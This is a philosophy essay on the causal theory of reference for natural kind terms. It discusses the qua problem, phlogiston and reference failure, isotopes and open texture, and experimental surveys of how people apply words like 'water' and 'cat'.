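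Richard Miller objected in 1992 that such a skill is not specific enough. Someone who picks out kangaroos is also picking out hopping marsupials, speedy herbivores and tourist attractions. Miller therefore looked at how the speaker acquired the skill. In his version, a speaker who sees *x* can ground a word in kind *Q* if *x*, as a *Q*, causes her to acquire a reliable ability to recognise *Q*s. We can test whether a kangaroo affected her simply as a marsupial by asking what would have happened if she had seen a koala, which is a marsupial but not a kangaroo. She would presumably have learned to recognise koalas and not marsupials in general, so the kangaroo did not affect her simply as a marsupial.

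Jutronić replies that the animal in front of the speaker is both a kangaroo and a marsupial, and she still has to think of it as one or the other. This seems too quick, because whether she will call the next koala she meets a "kangaroo" is a fact about her, whatever she was thinking when she named the first animal. Jutronić's better objection is that people can name things they cannot reliably recognise. Kripke's baptiser could not tell gold from the pyrites among her nuggets, so on Miller's account it is hard to see how she could have named gold.

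Other philosophers looked for the relevant difference in the brain. Penelope Maddy argued in 1984 that it lies in "cell assemblies", groups of neurons that respond together. Repeatedly seeing triangles joins the assemblies that respond to corners into a larger one that responds to the whole triangle. What a person names when she looks at a triangle would then depend on which assembly is active. Dan Ryder proposed in 2004 that a brain cell adjusts to whatever makes certain properties occur together. Manes, hooves and neighing occur together in horses, while the ability to move spontaneously is common to animals generally. Whether a cell stands for horses or for animals depends on which of these patterns trained it.

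Devitt later wondered whether the qua problem belongs more to psychology than to philosophy, and findings of this kind could show whether a speaker has grouped together horses or animals in general. But a cell that responds to gold will probably also respond to pyrites. The response to pyrites counts as a mistake only if the theory includes what trained the cell as well as what triggers it. The remaining purely causal theories rely on such causes and do not require the speaker to recognise anything.

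### Adam and the elephant

Deutsch (2021), in *Is There a “Qua Problem” for a Purely Causal Account of Reference*, argues that the qua problem is an illusion. He thinks people can name things they are ignorant of or mistaken about, and that this suggests many words got their reference purely causally.

Papic sets out Deutsch's argument, which borrows an example from Miller. Someone pours hot acid into a glass beaker and the beaker breaks. It breaks because the liquid is hot, not because it is acidic, and nobody finds this mysterious. In the parallel case, Adam is walking through a forest, sees a large, strange creature and says "I dub this an 'elephant'". The creature is also grey, loud and a mammal, but according to Deutsch it caused Adam's words by being an elephant. Deutsch concludes that the word names elephants and that nothing more needs explaining.

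The argument needs some way of telling which properties of a cause matter to its effect. Deutsch does not supply one, but he cites philosophers who discuss a counterfactual test, and Papic assumes that he would accept it:

*F* is causally relevant ⇔ if the cause had not been *F*, the effect would not have occurred.

Suppose a hot, acidic liquid breaks a beaker. The heat is relevant because the beaker would not have broken if the liquid had been cold, but the acidity is irrelevant because the beaker would have broken without it. Similarly, Adam would not have said "I dub this an 'elephant'" if the creature had not been an elephant, but he would still have said it if the creature had been quiet.

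Papic answers that many other properties pass the same test. The beaker would not have broken if the glass had been thicker or the air pressure different. This is not a problem for the beaker, because its breaking can depend on many conditions at once, but a word with a definite meaning must name exactly one property. Adam would not have spoken if the elephant had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, yet "elephant" does not mean things of the animal's size or in its location. He also would not have spoken if he had not seen it, or if he had come to hunt instead of to name.

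Papic points out that which of these properties counts as *the* cause and which are background conditions depends on the interests of whoever is asking, so this distinction cannot provide an objective basis for reference. For example, people say that a candle caused a house fire, although the fire also needed oxygen.

The test also fails to separate the kinds that gave rise to the problem. If the creature had not been a mammal, it would not have been an elephant, and Adam might have met a giant lizard instead. If he would have said "elephant" only to an elephant, he would not have said it to the lizard. So being a mammal, a vertebrate or an animal passes the test if being an elephant does. But it is doubtful that being an elephant passes. The creature most like an elephant without being one is something like a mammoth, and Adam, who had never seen either, would probably have given it the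 same name. Papic imagines an Adam who has already decided to call the next animal he sees an "elephant", and who would have said it even to a mouse.

This makes Adam's intentions important. Deutsch accepts that Adam intends to name something, but denies that the content of this intention helps fix the reference. Papic finds this arbitrary, because the intention is also causally relevant, and suggests that we might as well let its content settle the reference and adopt a hybrid theory. This last step is less secure than the rest, because although Adam must intend to name something, it does not follow that he must have a description of its kind in mind. The point about uniqueness does not depend on that step, so a purely causal theory still has to specify which of the many causes counts.

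### The property that explains the others

A more recent proposal tries to single out that cause. Reinikainen's 2024 version, which Schloeder discusses, relies on what metaphysicians call "super-explanatory" properties, which explain many of a kind's other properties and why they occur together. For water, this property is its molecular structure, which explains its boiling point, freezing point and ability to dissolve things. For cats, it is a combination of genes, ancestry and development. Someone pointing at a cat speaks because of what she perceives, such as its whiskers and its hunting. Being a cat explains why one creature has all these features, so that is the property she names.

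This rules out several of the properties that pass the counterfactual test. The cat's position in front of the speaker helped cause her words, but it does not explain the whiskers. It also handles the demon cats, because some demonic nature would explain their whiskers and hunting, and "cat" would name creatures with that nature.

Being a feline also explains a good deal about a cat, but according to the theory, it does not explain the vast majority of what the speaker perceives, whereas being a cat does. Suppose she notices 20 properties of a Siamese cat. Being a mammal explains 8 of them, being a feline 14, being a cat 18, and being a Siamese all 20. If the word names the property that explains the *most*, it means "Siamese". If the property only has to explain the vast majority, being a cat and being a Siamese both qualify, so the theory excludes the wider kinds but not the narrower ones.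 A defender might say that a breed is not a natural kind because breeders made it, but the Sumatran tiger, a subspecies that nobody bred, raises the same difficulty for "tiger".

Pointing at more samples helps settle which kind is being named. If the speaker points at a Siamese, a tabby and a ginger cat, only the properties they share need explaining, and being a Siamese explains nothing about the tabby. On this theory, speakers introduce words for wider kinds in the same way. If someone points at a cat, a horse and a whale and calls each a "mammal", the samples share few properties, and being a mammal explains those few. On this view people can name cats first and mammals later, while on the hybrid theory they need a word such as "animal" to name cats.

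The history of "mammal" suggests that samples alone are not enough. Carl Linnaeus introduced the class Mammalia in 1758, and a European naturalist first described the echidna in 1792. None of the mammals Linnaeus knew laid eggs, so the group of mammals that bear live young explains at least as much about his samples as the wider group that includes echidnas. Biologists count echidnas as mammals, but the theory gives no reason why the word should ever have applied to them. Linnaeus, however, also relied on a description. He named the class after the breasts with which mothers feed their young, and echidnas produce milk, though they have no nipples. This description seems to be why "mammal" applies to echidnas.

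### Reference to several kinds at once

The first naming may not have to pick out a single kind. The American philosopher Hartry Field argued in 1973 that Newton's word "mass" "partially referred" to two quantities that physicists now distinguish, relativistic mass and proper mass, without referring definitely to either. Raatikainen recommends adding this idea to the causal theory, together with Devitt's idea that later encounters with a thing ground its name again. A word's reference can then become more definite as people keep using it. After one sighting, the explorer's "echidna" might refer partially to echidnas and partially to monotremes. If she later meets a platypus and gives it a different name, "echidna" no longer refers partially to monotremes.

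Iikawa and Sasaki object that partial reference gives up the main advantage of the causal theory. If people in the sixteenth century could not distinguish H₂O from XYZ, their word "water" would have referred partially to both, and someone who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have said nothing definitely false. This follows only if the candidates for what they named include a kind defined by water's appearance. If the candidates are the chemical kinds their samples belonged to, XYZ is not among them, because nobody on Earth had had a sample of it. But a causal theorist who says this needs a reason for excluding the kind "clear, drinkable liquid", which the samples also belonged to.

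### Why "phlogiston" names nothing

Eighteenth-century chemists believed that whatever can burn contains a substance called phlogiston, which escapes when it burns. Their successors found that burning things take up oxygen from the air, and concluded that phlogiston does not exist. A theory of naming should be able to explain how a word like "phlogiston" can fail to name anything.

This is awkward for a purely causal theory, because something does cause combustion. Hao gives the usual objection in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms*. If chemists introduced "phlogiston" as a name for whatever causes combustion, the word referred to oxygen all along, and phlogiston exists. Since most effects have some cause, reference becomes too easy. Hao notes that recent defenders of the purely causal theory, including Deutsch, agree that highly theoretical words need separate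 treatment.

For visible things, purely causal theorists can still explain failure without descriptions. According to Schloeder, Reinikainen allows a baptism to fail if the sample has no super-explanatory property. The people whom courts condemned as witches, for instance, shared no nature that set them apart from others. But on this account, a word sometimes refers to something when many people would say it refers to nothing. Thomasson imagines ornithologists who coin "Key sparrow" for some birds in Florida that turn out to be robots planted by a birdwatcher. She thinks that there are then no Key sparrows. The hybrid theory also implies this, because the namers thought of the robots as birds. But the robots share a maker and a design, so on the purely causal account the word refers to them. People who call the demons cats may still hesitate to call the robots sparrows, perhaps because "cat"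 has long been in use and "Key sparrow" is new.

The hybrid theory correctly implies that "phlogiston" refers to nothing, since nothing fits the chemists' description. But it risks implying the same about words that do refer to something. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier wrongly thought that oxygen was the source of all acids. Iikawa and Sasaki point out that we still count him among its discoverers, so his word must have referred to it.

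Putnam tried to separate the two cases with a "principle of the benefit of doubt". If a speaker describes a thing wrongly but would accept a reasonable correction, we should count her as having referred to it. Niels Bohr's early description of electrons was false, but he would have accepted a better one, and later did. Putnam thought we would have to change the description of "phlogiston" unreasonably to make the word refer to oxygen. Hao agrees with both judgements, but objects that Putnam gives no way to tell reasonable corrections from unreasonable ones.

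Causal descriptivism, as Stathis Psillos formulated it, requires the referent to cause the observed phenomena *in the way the description says*. Oxygen helps to cause combustion, but it does not escape from the burning object as phlogiston was supposed to, so "phlogiston" does not refer to oxygen. It is hard to decide how much the description should include. Early physicists thought that an electron has a definite position and momentum at every moment, which is false according to quantum mechanics. If the description includes that belief, nothing fits it, and there are no electrons.

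Hao solves this by including the experiment in the description. The namer must know what the thing does and how to build the apparatus in which it does so. In a cloud chamber, where charged particles leave visible trails, electrons appear to have a definite position and momentum because the instrument is too coarse to show otherwise. Anyone who builds such a chamber today will detect electrons with it. By contrast, there are no experimental conditions under which a substance escapes from burning things and causes them to burn.

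In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley focused sunlight on mercuric oxide and collected a gas in which a candle burned with an unusually strong flame. He called it "dephlogisticated air" because he thought it contained no phlogiston and could therefore absorb more of it than ordinary air. Hao argues that Priestley was referring to oxygen, because he correctly described how to produce the gas and what it does. Kitcher had earlier distinguished such uses of the term from others, in which Priestley meant whatever fitted the phlogiston theory and so referred to nothing.

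The same reasoning has the odd consequence that whether "phlogiston" refers to anything may depend on the occasion. In the 1780s the Irish chemist Richard Kirwan identified phlogiston with "inflammable air", the gas we call hydrogen. If Priestley could refer to oxygen with a jar of it in front of him, Kirwan could presumably refer to hydrogen by saying "phlogiston" with a jar of hydrogen in front of him.

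On Iikawa and Sasaki's theory, an old word refers to whatever uniquely satisfies the central causal description that a relevant later theory associates with it. The later theory must also share some descriptions with the earlier speakers and explain why these are true. Lavoisier's word "oxygen" referred to oxygen, despite his mistake about acids, because he knew how to produce the gas and modern chemists accept and explain what he knew. "Phlogiston" refers to nothing, because no later theory gives it a description that anything satisfies.

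Yet modern chemists also believe, like the phlogiston theorists, that something besides heat and fuel plays a part in combustion, and they explain it by oxygen. "Phlogiston" does not name oxygen because modern chemists do not regard the two words as names of one substance. Iikawa and Sasaki say that a later theory is relevant only if later speakers are disposed to see such a continuity. Whether a word fails to refer therefore depends partly on later speakers' attitudes. Iikawa and Sasaki follow Psillos in holding that "luminiferous ether", the nineteenth-century term for the medium thought to carry light, referred to the electromagnetic field, since Einstein reinterpreted it that way. But many physicists would say that there is no ether, so the theory needs a way to settle whose attitude counts.

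Hao objects that this theory does not require a link between a word and the phenomena in which scientists detected what it names, so it misses the difference between naming the cause of something observed and naming something whose existence is a guess. When the physicist Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, he was not explaining any particular experiment. On Hao's account, "quark" then stood for whatever fitted Gell-Mann's description, if anything did, and later experiments fixed its reference. If nothing had fitted the description, the word would have been empty. "Phlogiston" is empty for a different reason, since the phlogiston theorists had tried to name the cause of something that everyone could see.

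## Deciding which new things the word applies to

Even if the samples are good and the word names a single kind, people still have to decide what else belongs to that kind. Suppose a traveller finds a clear liquid in a cave. Under Kripke's and Putnam's rule, it is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the samples, so whether it is water depends on what "same" means.

### Sameness as a matter for research

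For "water", the relation is Putnam's "same L", which holds between two liquids that agree in their important physical properties. In "The Meaning of 'Meaning'", Putnam called it a theoretical relation because finding out whether two liquids are same L may take any amount of research, and later research can overturn even a confident answer. Someone who called XYZ "water" in 1750 would therefore have been using the right standard but would have been wrong about whether XYZ met it.

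In *Kind Words and Understanding*, Platts describes how research gradually replaces the word "same". Scientists look for the structure that best explains the samples' yellowness and weight, allowing for impurities such as copper. After that, anything with the same atomic structure as the samples is gold, and physicists can eventually specify that structure.

Putnam uses the example of Archimedes to argue that the standard applied all along. Suppose that a lump of metal passes every test for gold known in Archimedes' day but fails modern tests. Archimedes would have called it gold, and Putnam holds that he would have been wrong. A sceptic may ask who is to say so. Putnam answers that we are, using the best theory we have, and that Archimedes could have been brought to agree. For example, the lump might have separated into two metals when melted. Archimedes would then have seen that it did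 not behave like his other gold, and if someone had explained that its structure was different, he would have accepted that it was not gold.

Putnam also described "same L" as an equivalence relation, which sorts all liquids into groups that do not overlap. Such a relation must be transitive: if *a* is the same liquid as *b*, and *b* is the same liquid as *c*, then *a* is the same liquid as *c*. But agreement in important properties is not always transitive. Imagine a row of 101 glasses that goes from pure water to pure alcohol in steps of one percentage point. If a difference of one point never matters, each glass holds the same liquid as the next, and it follows by transitivity that alcohol is the same liquid as water. Somebody therefore has to decide how much impurity is too much. Putnam gave the extension of "water" as H₂O "give or take impurities", which leaves that decision open.

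### Silicon tigers

Putnam admitted that which properties are important depends on people's interests. Normally the important properties of a liquid are what it is ultimately made of and how the parts are arranged, since these produce its familiar characteristics. But "water" may mean the chemically pure substance in one conversation and the stuff in Lake Michigan in another. People sometimes count vapour as water, and someone who uses XYZ as water may call it "water" too. Putnam also imagined explorers finding animals on Mars that look just like tigers but whose chemistry is based on silicon instead of carbon. He said that whether they are tigers depends on the context.

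Putnam thought there were limits on which things a word could apply to. A critic had suggested that in the main sense of "lemon", anything with enough of a lemon's visible characteristics is a lemon. Putnam called that sense extremely deviant, because a machine that looked and tasted like a lemon would count as one.

The American historian of science Thomas Kuhn took the point about interests further. According to Kuukkanen (2010), in *Kuhn on Essentialism and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Kuhn showed that Putnam's "essential" property may be necessary for belonging to a kind but not sufficient. Ice and steam are also H₂O, but Kuhn held that in 1750 "water" applied only to the liquid. Putnam's definition avoids this problem by requiring that both samples be liquids, but then being H₂O is only part of what makes something water. Kuhn thought that similarities and differences between things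 determine what a word applies to, so learning "water" also means learning how water differs from other things.

Putnam later distanced himself from Kripke's view that substances have essences. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that he could not then still deny that the liquid on Twin Earth is water, because that judgement relied on a single, general notion of "same substance", which he had given up. This is a fair criticism if people's interests in liquids vary widely. But people mostly want to know what will happen if they drink a liquid, boil it or mix it with something else, and composition explains all of these. Their interests can therefore lead them to classify liquids by composition in case after case, even if liquids have no essences.

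### Jade, lead and heavy water

In *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* (2003), the philosopher Joseph LaPorte writes that Chinese craftsmen carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite reached them in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. By his account, they noticed that jadeite was a different stone but came to accept it as jade. Putnam, by contrast, wrote that the Chinese recognise no difference between the two minerals.

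If LaPorte is right, the early samples were all nephrite. By Putnam's rule, jadeite was then not jade, and calling it jade was either a mistake or a change in what the word meant. It was not an ordinary mistake, because people had noticed the difference. A defender of Putnam can say they knowingly widened the word's meaning. LaPorte thinks their earlier use of the word had not settled whether jadeite was jade.

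A similar question arose in 1913, when the English chemist Frederick Soddy reported that ten places in the periodic table held more than forty substances. No chemical method could separate substances that shared a place, although their atoms differed in weight. One of these substances, radium G, forms by radioactive decay. It behaved just like lead, but its calculated atomic weight was 206.0, while that of ordinary lead was 207.1.

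Schloeder describes two ways chemists could have put this. Soddy wrote that such products should count as lead, while his colleague Alexander Russell thought that radium G was a different element that nobody could separate from lead. Chemists now follow Soddy and call the two substances isotopes of one element, meaning that their atoms have the same number of protons (82 for lead) but different numbers of neutrons. Schloeder finds no debate in the publications of the time about what "lead" or "element" really meant. Chemists used both ways of speaking, and Soddy himself went back and forth, until talk of "isotopes of an element" prevailed about ten years later. Schloeder concludes that the meaning of "lead" had left open whether the word applied to such products.

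Lead is an imperfect example for this conclusion. Later measurements showed that an ordinary lump of lead is a mixture of four isotopes, and about a quarter of it is the same isotope as radium G. No single isotope makes up almost all of the lump, but every atom in it has 82 protons. If Kripke's baptiser named the substance that makes up almost all of her sample, she named the element, and radium G was lead all along. To disagree, Russell would have had to say that a quarter of every lump of lead is not lead, or that "lead" names a mixture.

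Gold suits Schloeder's purpose better, because all natural gold consists of a single isotope, gold-197. Every nugget ever used as a sample therefore belongs to both the element and the isotope. In 1945 the Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a substance that passed all the chemical tests for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation, and asked whether it would be gold. Gold-198, which nuclear reactors produce, comes close to his example, since it is chemically gold but radioactive. Physicists call it gold with good reason, because the number of protons explains gold's colour, softness and chemical behaviour. But gold's weight, by which people have recognised it since antiquity, comes mostly from its neutrons. The nuggets alone therefore did not determine that "gold" applies to the element rather than only to the isotope.

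Heavy water is an even harder case. Its molecules contain deuterium, an isotope of hydrogen with about twice the usual mass. Since deuterium is hydrogen, heavy water is H₂O, and it looks like ordinary water, but it freezes at nearly 4 °C, seeds do not germinate in it, and an animal that drinks nothing else will die. The two isotopes also differ enough in mass that chemists can separate them by passing an electric current through water, so Soddy's reason for treating isotopes as one element is weaker here. LaPorte argues that if people had come across heavy water in quantity before they knew any chemistry, they would not have been wrong to refuse to call it water.

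*Water is not H2O* questions a general assumption behind such cases, that the ordinary kind water corresponds to the chemical kind consisting of all H₂O molecules. If the two don't correspond, chemists could learn everything about the molecules without thereby learning which of them people call water.

### Onions, fish and guinea pigs

Everyday words for plants and animals often match no scientific group, as the British philosopher John Dupré argued in 1981. The lily family, as botanists then defined it, included onions and garlic, but people don't call onions lilies. The word "moth" covers every insect in one order except the butterflies, and moths do not form a single branch of the tree of life. Dupré concluded that living things can legitimately be classified in many ways, and that cooks and gardeners are not mistaken when they classify them differently from biologists.

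The same problem affects Kripke's remark that biologists corrected the layman's opinion about whales without needing to change his concept of a fish. Lungfish are more closely related to cows than to salmon, so any branch of the tree of life that contains both salmon and lungfish also contains cows, whales and people. If "fish" names that branch, whales are fish. If it names animals that live in water and have gills and fins, whales are not fish, but then a list of features, not ancestry, excludes them.

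"The Guinea-Pig Is Not a Rodent", a 1996 paper by geneticists in *Nature*, argued that every ancestor guinea pigs share with mice and rats is also an ancestor of primates. If so, biologists could have excluded guinea pigs from the rodents, included primates among them, or stopped using "rodent" as the name of a group with a common ancestry. LaPorte holds that none of these conclusions was quite right or quite wrong on the earlier use of the word. Biologists have since gone back to counting guinea pigs as rodents, so the choice is now hypothetical.

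Kripke's rule about deviant items may give an answer even here. If almost all the animals used as samples were mice, rats and squirrels, then guinea pigs were like the few pieces of pyrites among the gold, and "rodent" never applied to them. But this answer depends on which animals the first users of the word had in front of them, and biologists did not look into that.

### Discovering an answer or choosing one

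LaPorte and Schloeder describe what Waismann called "open texture". A word has open texture if there are possible situations in which its meaning does not determine whether it applies, however carefully people have defined it. Schloeder's example is "mother". Until recently, the woman who produced the egg was always the woman who carried the child. Doctors can now transfer an embryo from one woman to another, and the older use of "mother" does not determine which of them is the mother, or whether both are.

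Open texture is different from vagueness. A vague word such as "bald" has borderline cases, which lie between people who are clearly bald and people who clearly are not. LaPorte treats open questions about "rodent" as hidden vagueness, but Schloeder objects that guinea pigs would not lie between clear rodents and clear non-rodents. On the 1996 family tree, primates were closer to mice than guinea pigs were. Neither of the two women is halfway between being a mother and not being one, either.

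Schloeder uses open texture to argue against the baptism model. If a baptism had fixed the inner constitution that makes something lead, there would have been a fact in 1913 about whether radium G was lead. Scientists ought to discover such facts rather than decide them. But Soddy and his colleagues seem to have chosen a way of speaking because it was convenient, and they did nothing wrong. Schloeder infers that there was no such fact, and therefore that no baptism had fixed what makes something lead.

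A defender of baptism can reply that there was a fact about what the word applied to, but chemists had more important things to consider, such as keeping the periodic table simple. Schloeder answers that this would mean chemists were willing to change the facts for convenience, which is bad science. This answer seems too strong. If chemists had adopted Russell's way of speaking, nothing about radium G would have changed except what people called it. Similarly, when astronomers voted on a definition of "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped counting as one, but nobody had to deny anything they knew about Pluto.

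A baptism might also settle some cases and leave others open, as it would if "gold" had referred partially to the element and partially to the isotope. Schloeder rejects this too, arguing that it would then be a fact that the new case was undecided, and that scientists would have to respect this fact, perhaps by dropping the word. But if scientists learned that the case was undecided, they would be free to decide it.

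Putnam's story about Archimedes suggests a way to tell the cases apart, which is to ask what past speakers would have said if they had known more. The order in which Archimedes learned the facts about the false gold hardly matters, because they all count against calling it gold. The order might matter a great deal for heavy water. He might call it a heavy kind of water if he first learned that it has the same formula as water, but a poison that looks like water if he first saw it kill his goats. It seems reasonable to say that speakers discover whether a word applies when, if well informed, they would reach the same answer whatever they learned first, and that they choose when they would not.

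### How ordinary speakers judge

Kripke and Putnam relied on their own sense of what people would say. Psychologists and philosophers have since studied what other people say, usually by describing a surprising discovery and asking whether a word still applies.

In an early study, published in 1994, the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people how much H₂O various real liquids contain. Tobia, Newman and Knobe report in *Water is and is not H2O* that her participants put tea at 91 per cent and salt water at 83 per cent, although people call salt water "water" and do not call tea "water". Malt concluded that something besides H₂O affects what people count as water. But this evidence concerns which name people normally use. It would be odd to offer a guest tea and call it "water", even for someone who agrees that the cup contains mostly water.

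Braisby, Franks and Hampton, in *On the Psychological Basis for Rigid Designation*, tested Putnam's robot-cat thought experiment on 37 students in London, using stories about the words "cat", "water", "tiger", "gold", "bronze", "lemon" and "oak". In one kind of story, scientists discover that all cats are robots controlled from Mars, including the student's own cat, Tibby. In another, only Tibby turns out to be a robot. The students then marked statements as true or false, including "Tibby is a cat, though we were wrong about her being a mammal" and "Tibby is not a cat, though she is a robot controlled from Mars".

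When the discovery concerned the whole kind, students accepted statements of the first form 90 per cent of the time and those of the second form 23 per cent. These results mostly agree with Putnam's view. When the discovery concerned only one individual, students accepted the first form 51 per cent of the time and the second 64 per cent. On Putnam's view, a lone robot among real cats is not a cat, so about half of the answers to statements of the first form were wrong.

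The percentages for the lone robot add up to more than 100 because some students accepted both statements. In 20 per cent of these cases, a student either accepted both or rejected both. Braisby and colleagues suggest that the students used the word with different content in each statement. They concluded that the intuition behind rigid designation is not generally true of how people use words, and reached a similar conclusion in *Essentialism, word use, and concepts* (1996). That conclusion goes further than the figures for the whole kind support, since most of those answers were the ones Kripke and Putnam expected, but the evidence against Putnam is much stronger for the lone robot.

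In two experiments published in 2012, James Genone and Tania Lombrozo examined whether people judge what a word refers to by the description a person associates with it or by the word's causal history. Both factors affected judgments about natural kinds and nominal kinds. Individual participants relied on both, so the mixed results were not simply due to some participants being descriptivists and others causal theorists.

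Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that words for kinds have both a descriptive and a causal reading, and that the conversation determines which applies. One of their examples is the catoblepas, a beast with a very heavy head that medieval writers described, apparently from reports of wildebeest. People tended to deny that catoblepas exist but to agree that catoblepas are wildebeest. Since wildebeest exist, these answers are hard to reconcile if "catoblepas" has a single reading. However, people might accept the second statement because they take it to mean only that the animals in the reports were wildebeest.

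Tobia and colleagues designed their experiments to let people say that a word applies in one sense and not in another. They recruited 600 people online and analysed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each person read about something on Twin Earth that differed in underlying structure from gold, tigers or water. In some versions it looked and behaved like the familiar kind, and in others it did not. Participants then chose whether it was a member of the kind, was not a member, or was a member in one sense but ultimately "not truly" a member at all in another.

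| What the story described | A member in one sense but not in another | Simply a member | Simply not a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same appearance as gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Same appearance as tigers | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Same appearance as water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Different appearance from gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Different appearance from tigers | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Different appearance from water | 15% | 4% | 81% |

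Only a quarter of the participants gave Putnam's answer that the liquid on Twin Earth is simply not water. But even fewer said that it simply is water, so 79 per cent accepted that in at least one sense it is not water. Some participants may choose the "two senses" answer, that a thing belongs to the kind in one sense but not in another, whatever the story says, because between 15 and 25 per cent chose it even for things that had neither the appearance nor the structure of the kind.

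In a follow-up, 182 participants rated the two halves of the divided answer separately on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For things with the familiar appearance, average agreement was 4.73 that they belong in a sense and 4.39 that in a sense they do not, both slightly above the midpoint of 4. Tobia and colleagues mention that people may instead have been expressing an intermediate degree of membership, as someone might say that a man of five feet eleven is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense.

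The setting also affected people's answers. In another experiment, 456 people read about a university rule that required gold, tigers or water for a science test, a town rule that restricted their use, or no rule. They were more willing to count the Twin Earth substance or animal as a member of the kind under the town rule than under the university rule. The effect was small, and the setting accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in answers.

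Tobia and colleagues then tried a more realistic case, salmon that a laboratory had genetically modified to grow year-round. They asked 150 people online and 193 graduate students, mostly at Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale. Both groups were more willing to call the fish "salmon" at a farmers' market than in a laboratory. But participants had read in the story that the difference mattered only for scientific classification, which encouraged this result.

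In *Reports from Twin Earth* (2019), Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä report three experiments in which both appearance and underlying nature were central to people's judgements about whether a word applied. People were also more willing to apply a word the more closely the new sample resembled the standard ones. This is a difficulty for Putnam's "same L", which is an equivalence relation and so either holds or does not.

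Haukioja and colleagues later tested whether kind words are ambiguous, with one extension that depends on appearance and another that depends on underlying structure. In *Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023), 600 people read about newly discovered samples that looked just like a familiar kind but differed in underlying structure, such as a liquid like water that is not H₂O. Their answers to three different sets of questions did not confirm the ambiguity view's predictions. Appearance and underlying structure may therefore both count towards a single meaning.

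### Whether people can be wrong about their own words

Philosophers disagree about how much these results matter for reference. Jylkkä (2008) argues that intuitions about reference are judgements about what belongs to a category. Since people's concepts determine those judgements, he concludes that concepts also determine reference. If he is right, the surveys come close to measuring what words refer to.

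Kripke and Putnam can reply that people are often mistaken about what their words apply to, so majority opinion cannot settle a word's extension. Everyone surveyed in 1750 would have been willing to call XYZ "water", and on Putnam's theory they would all have been wrong.

This reply works less well against the modern surveys, because their stories tell participants about the underlying structure. Someone who knows that a liquid is XYZ and still calls it water is not mistaken about chemistry. She can only be mistaken about the rule for her own word, and on Briscoe's reconstruction, speakers' intentions determine that rule. If most speakers do not intend "water" to apply only to liquids with the structure of their samples, Putnam's formula does not describe their word, though it might still describe a word that chemists use. The surveys can therefore be evidence against a claim about ordinary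 English, but they do not show that nobody could name a kind the way Kripke and Putnam described.

Speakers may also intend to follow the experts, even when they would classify something differently themselves. Putnam thought that people rely on experts to tell whether a ring is gold. To test this, an experimenter would have to ask participants whether they would withdraw their answer if chemists disagreed. Asking them to classify a liquid is not enough. Hansen's *Experimental Philosophy of Language* discusses the related question of whether experts' judgements about words are more reliable than those of ordinary speakers. The salmon study doesn't answer that question, because graduate students in economics or sociology are not experts on fish or reference.

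*The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* questions whether essentialism is basic to Kripke's and Putnam's account of meaning. If it isn't, the finding by Braisby and colleagues that people do not classify strictly by essence is weaker evidence against the account than it seems. Putnam allowed for kinds whose members share no hidden structure.

In *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), Michael Devitt and Brian Porter object to the method, arguing that experimenters should test theories of reference against how people use a word, not their intuitions about what it refers to. When some of their own participants contradicted themselves, they took this as a sign that those people had not mastered the word. That may be right for an unfamiliar word, but the London students who contradicted themselves about Tibby had surely mastered "cat".

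We should also expect divided answers if "water" and "cat" have open texture, since participants then have to decide a case that the word's meaning leaves open. But people may also give divided answers when they are sure of the meaning but unsure what the experimenter is asking. An experimenter could try to separate these explanations by giving different groups the same facts about heavy water in different orders. If the order changed people's final answers, that would support LaPorte's view that calling heavy water "water" was a choice.

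## Keeping the word's meaning fixed after the naming

A woman introduces "cat" by pointing at an animal. Forty years later that animal is dead, she has forgotten what it looked like, and her grandson calls an animal in the barn a cat. Under Kripke's and Putnam's rule, he is right if it is of the same kind as the one she pointed at. But this holds only if something makes the word, as he uses it, still stand for that kind.

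### Samples as standards

The woman could have kept a sample. Wittgenstein imagined people defining "sepia" as the colour of a sample that they keep sealed in Paris, like the bar that once defined the metre. He said the bar was the one thing nobody could call either a metre long or not a metre long. People measured other things by comparing them with the bar, and comparing the bar with itself would have tested nothing. Kripke thought this must be wrong, since anyone with a ruler marked in inches could measure the bar.

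The history of the kilogram gives some support to both. Until 2019, a metal cylinder near Paris defined the kilogram. Around 1990, scientists found that the masses of the cylinder and its official copies had drifted apart by roughly 50 millionths of a gram in a century. By definition the cylinder still had a mass of exactly one kilogram, so the copies must have become heavier. Yet physicists could reasonably suspect that the cylinder had become lighter, because they had other ways of thinking about mass. They eventually replaced the cylinder with a definition based on a constant of nature, which shows that a sample remains the standard only while people go on treating it as one.

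People also have to use the sample in a particular way. Wittgenstein pointed out that a slip of pure green can be a sample of that exact shade or of everything greenish, depending on how people use it. A stuffed tabby in a glass case could likewise be a sample of tabbies or of all cats, and a label reading "standard cat" would help only visitors who already knew how to use "cat".

Most words have no official sample, so people rely on memory, but they do not always trust it. In Wittgenstein's example, someone mixes a colour from fixed chemical ingredients. If it looks brighter today than she remembers, she may conclude that the colour is the same and that she is mistaken.

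### The diary of a sensation

In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man has only his memory to rely on. He wants to keep a diary of a certain sensation. He cannot define it in words, so he concentrates on it, as if pointing at it inwardly, and writes "S". He then writes "S" every day he has the sensation. Wittgenstein objects that the man has no criterion for whether a later sensation is the same one. Whatever seems right to him will be right, "and that only means that here we can't talk about 'right'". Checking one such memory against another would be like buying several copies of a newspaper to make sure a story in it is true.

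Philosophers disagree about the details of this argument and even about its conclusion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*. Some think the problem is that the diarist's memory may deceive him. The British philosopher A. J. Ayer replied in 1954 that every check, including looking something up in a book, ends with somebody recognising something. Others think the inner pointing never settled what would count as the same sensation again, so the diarist has nothing to remember rightly or wrongly. Ayer's reply does not answer that objection.

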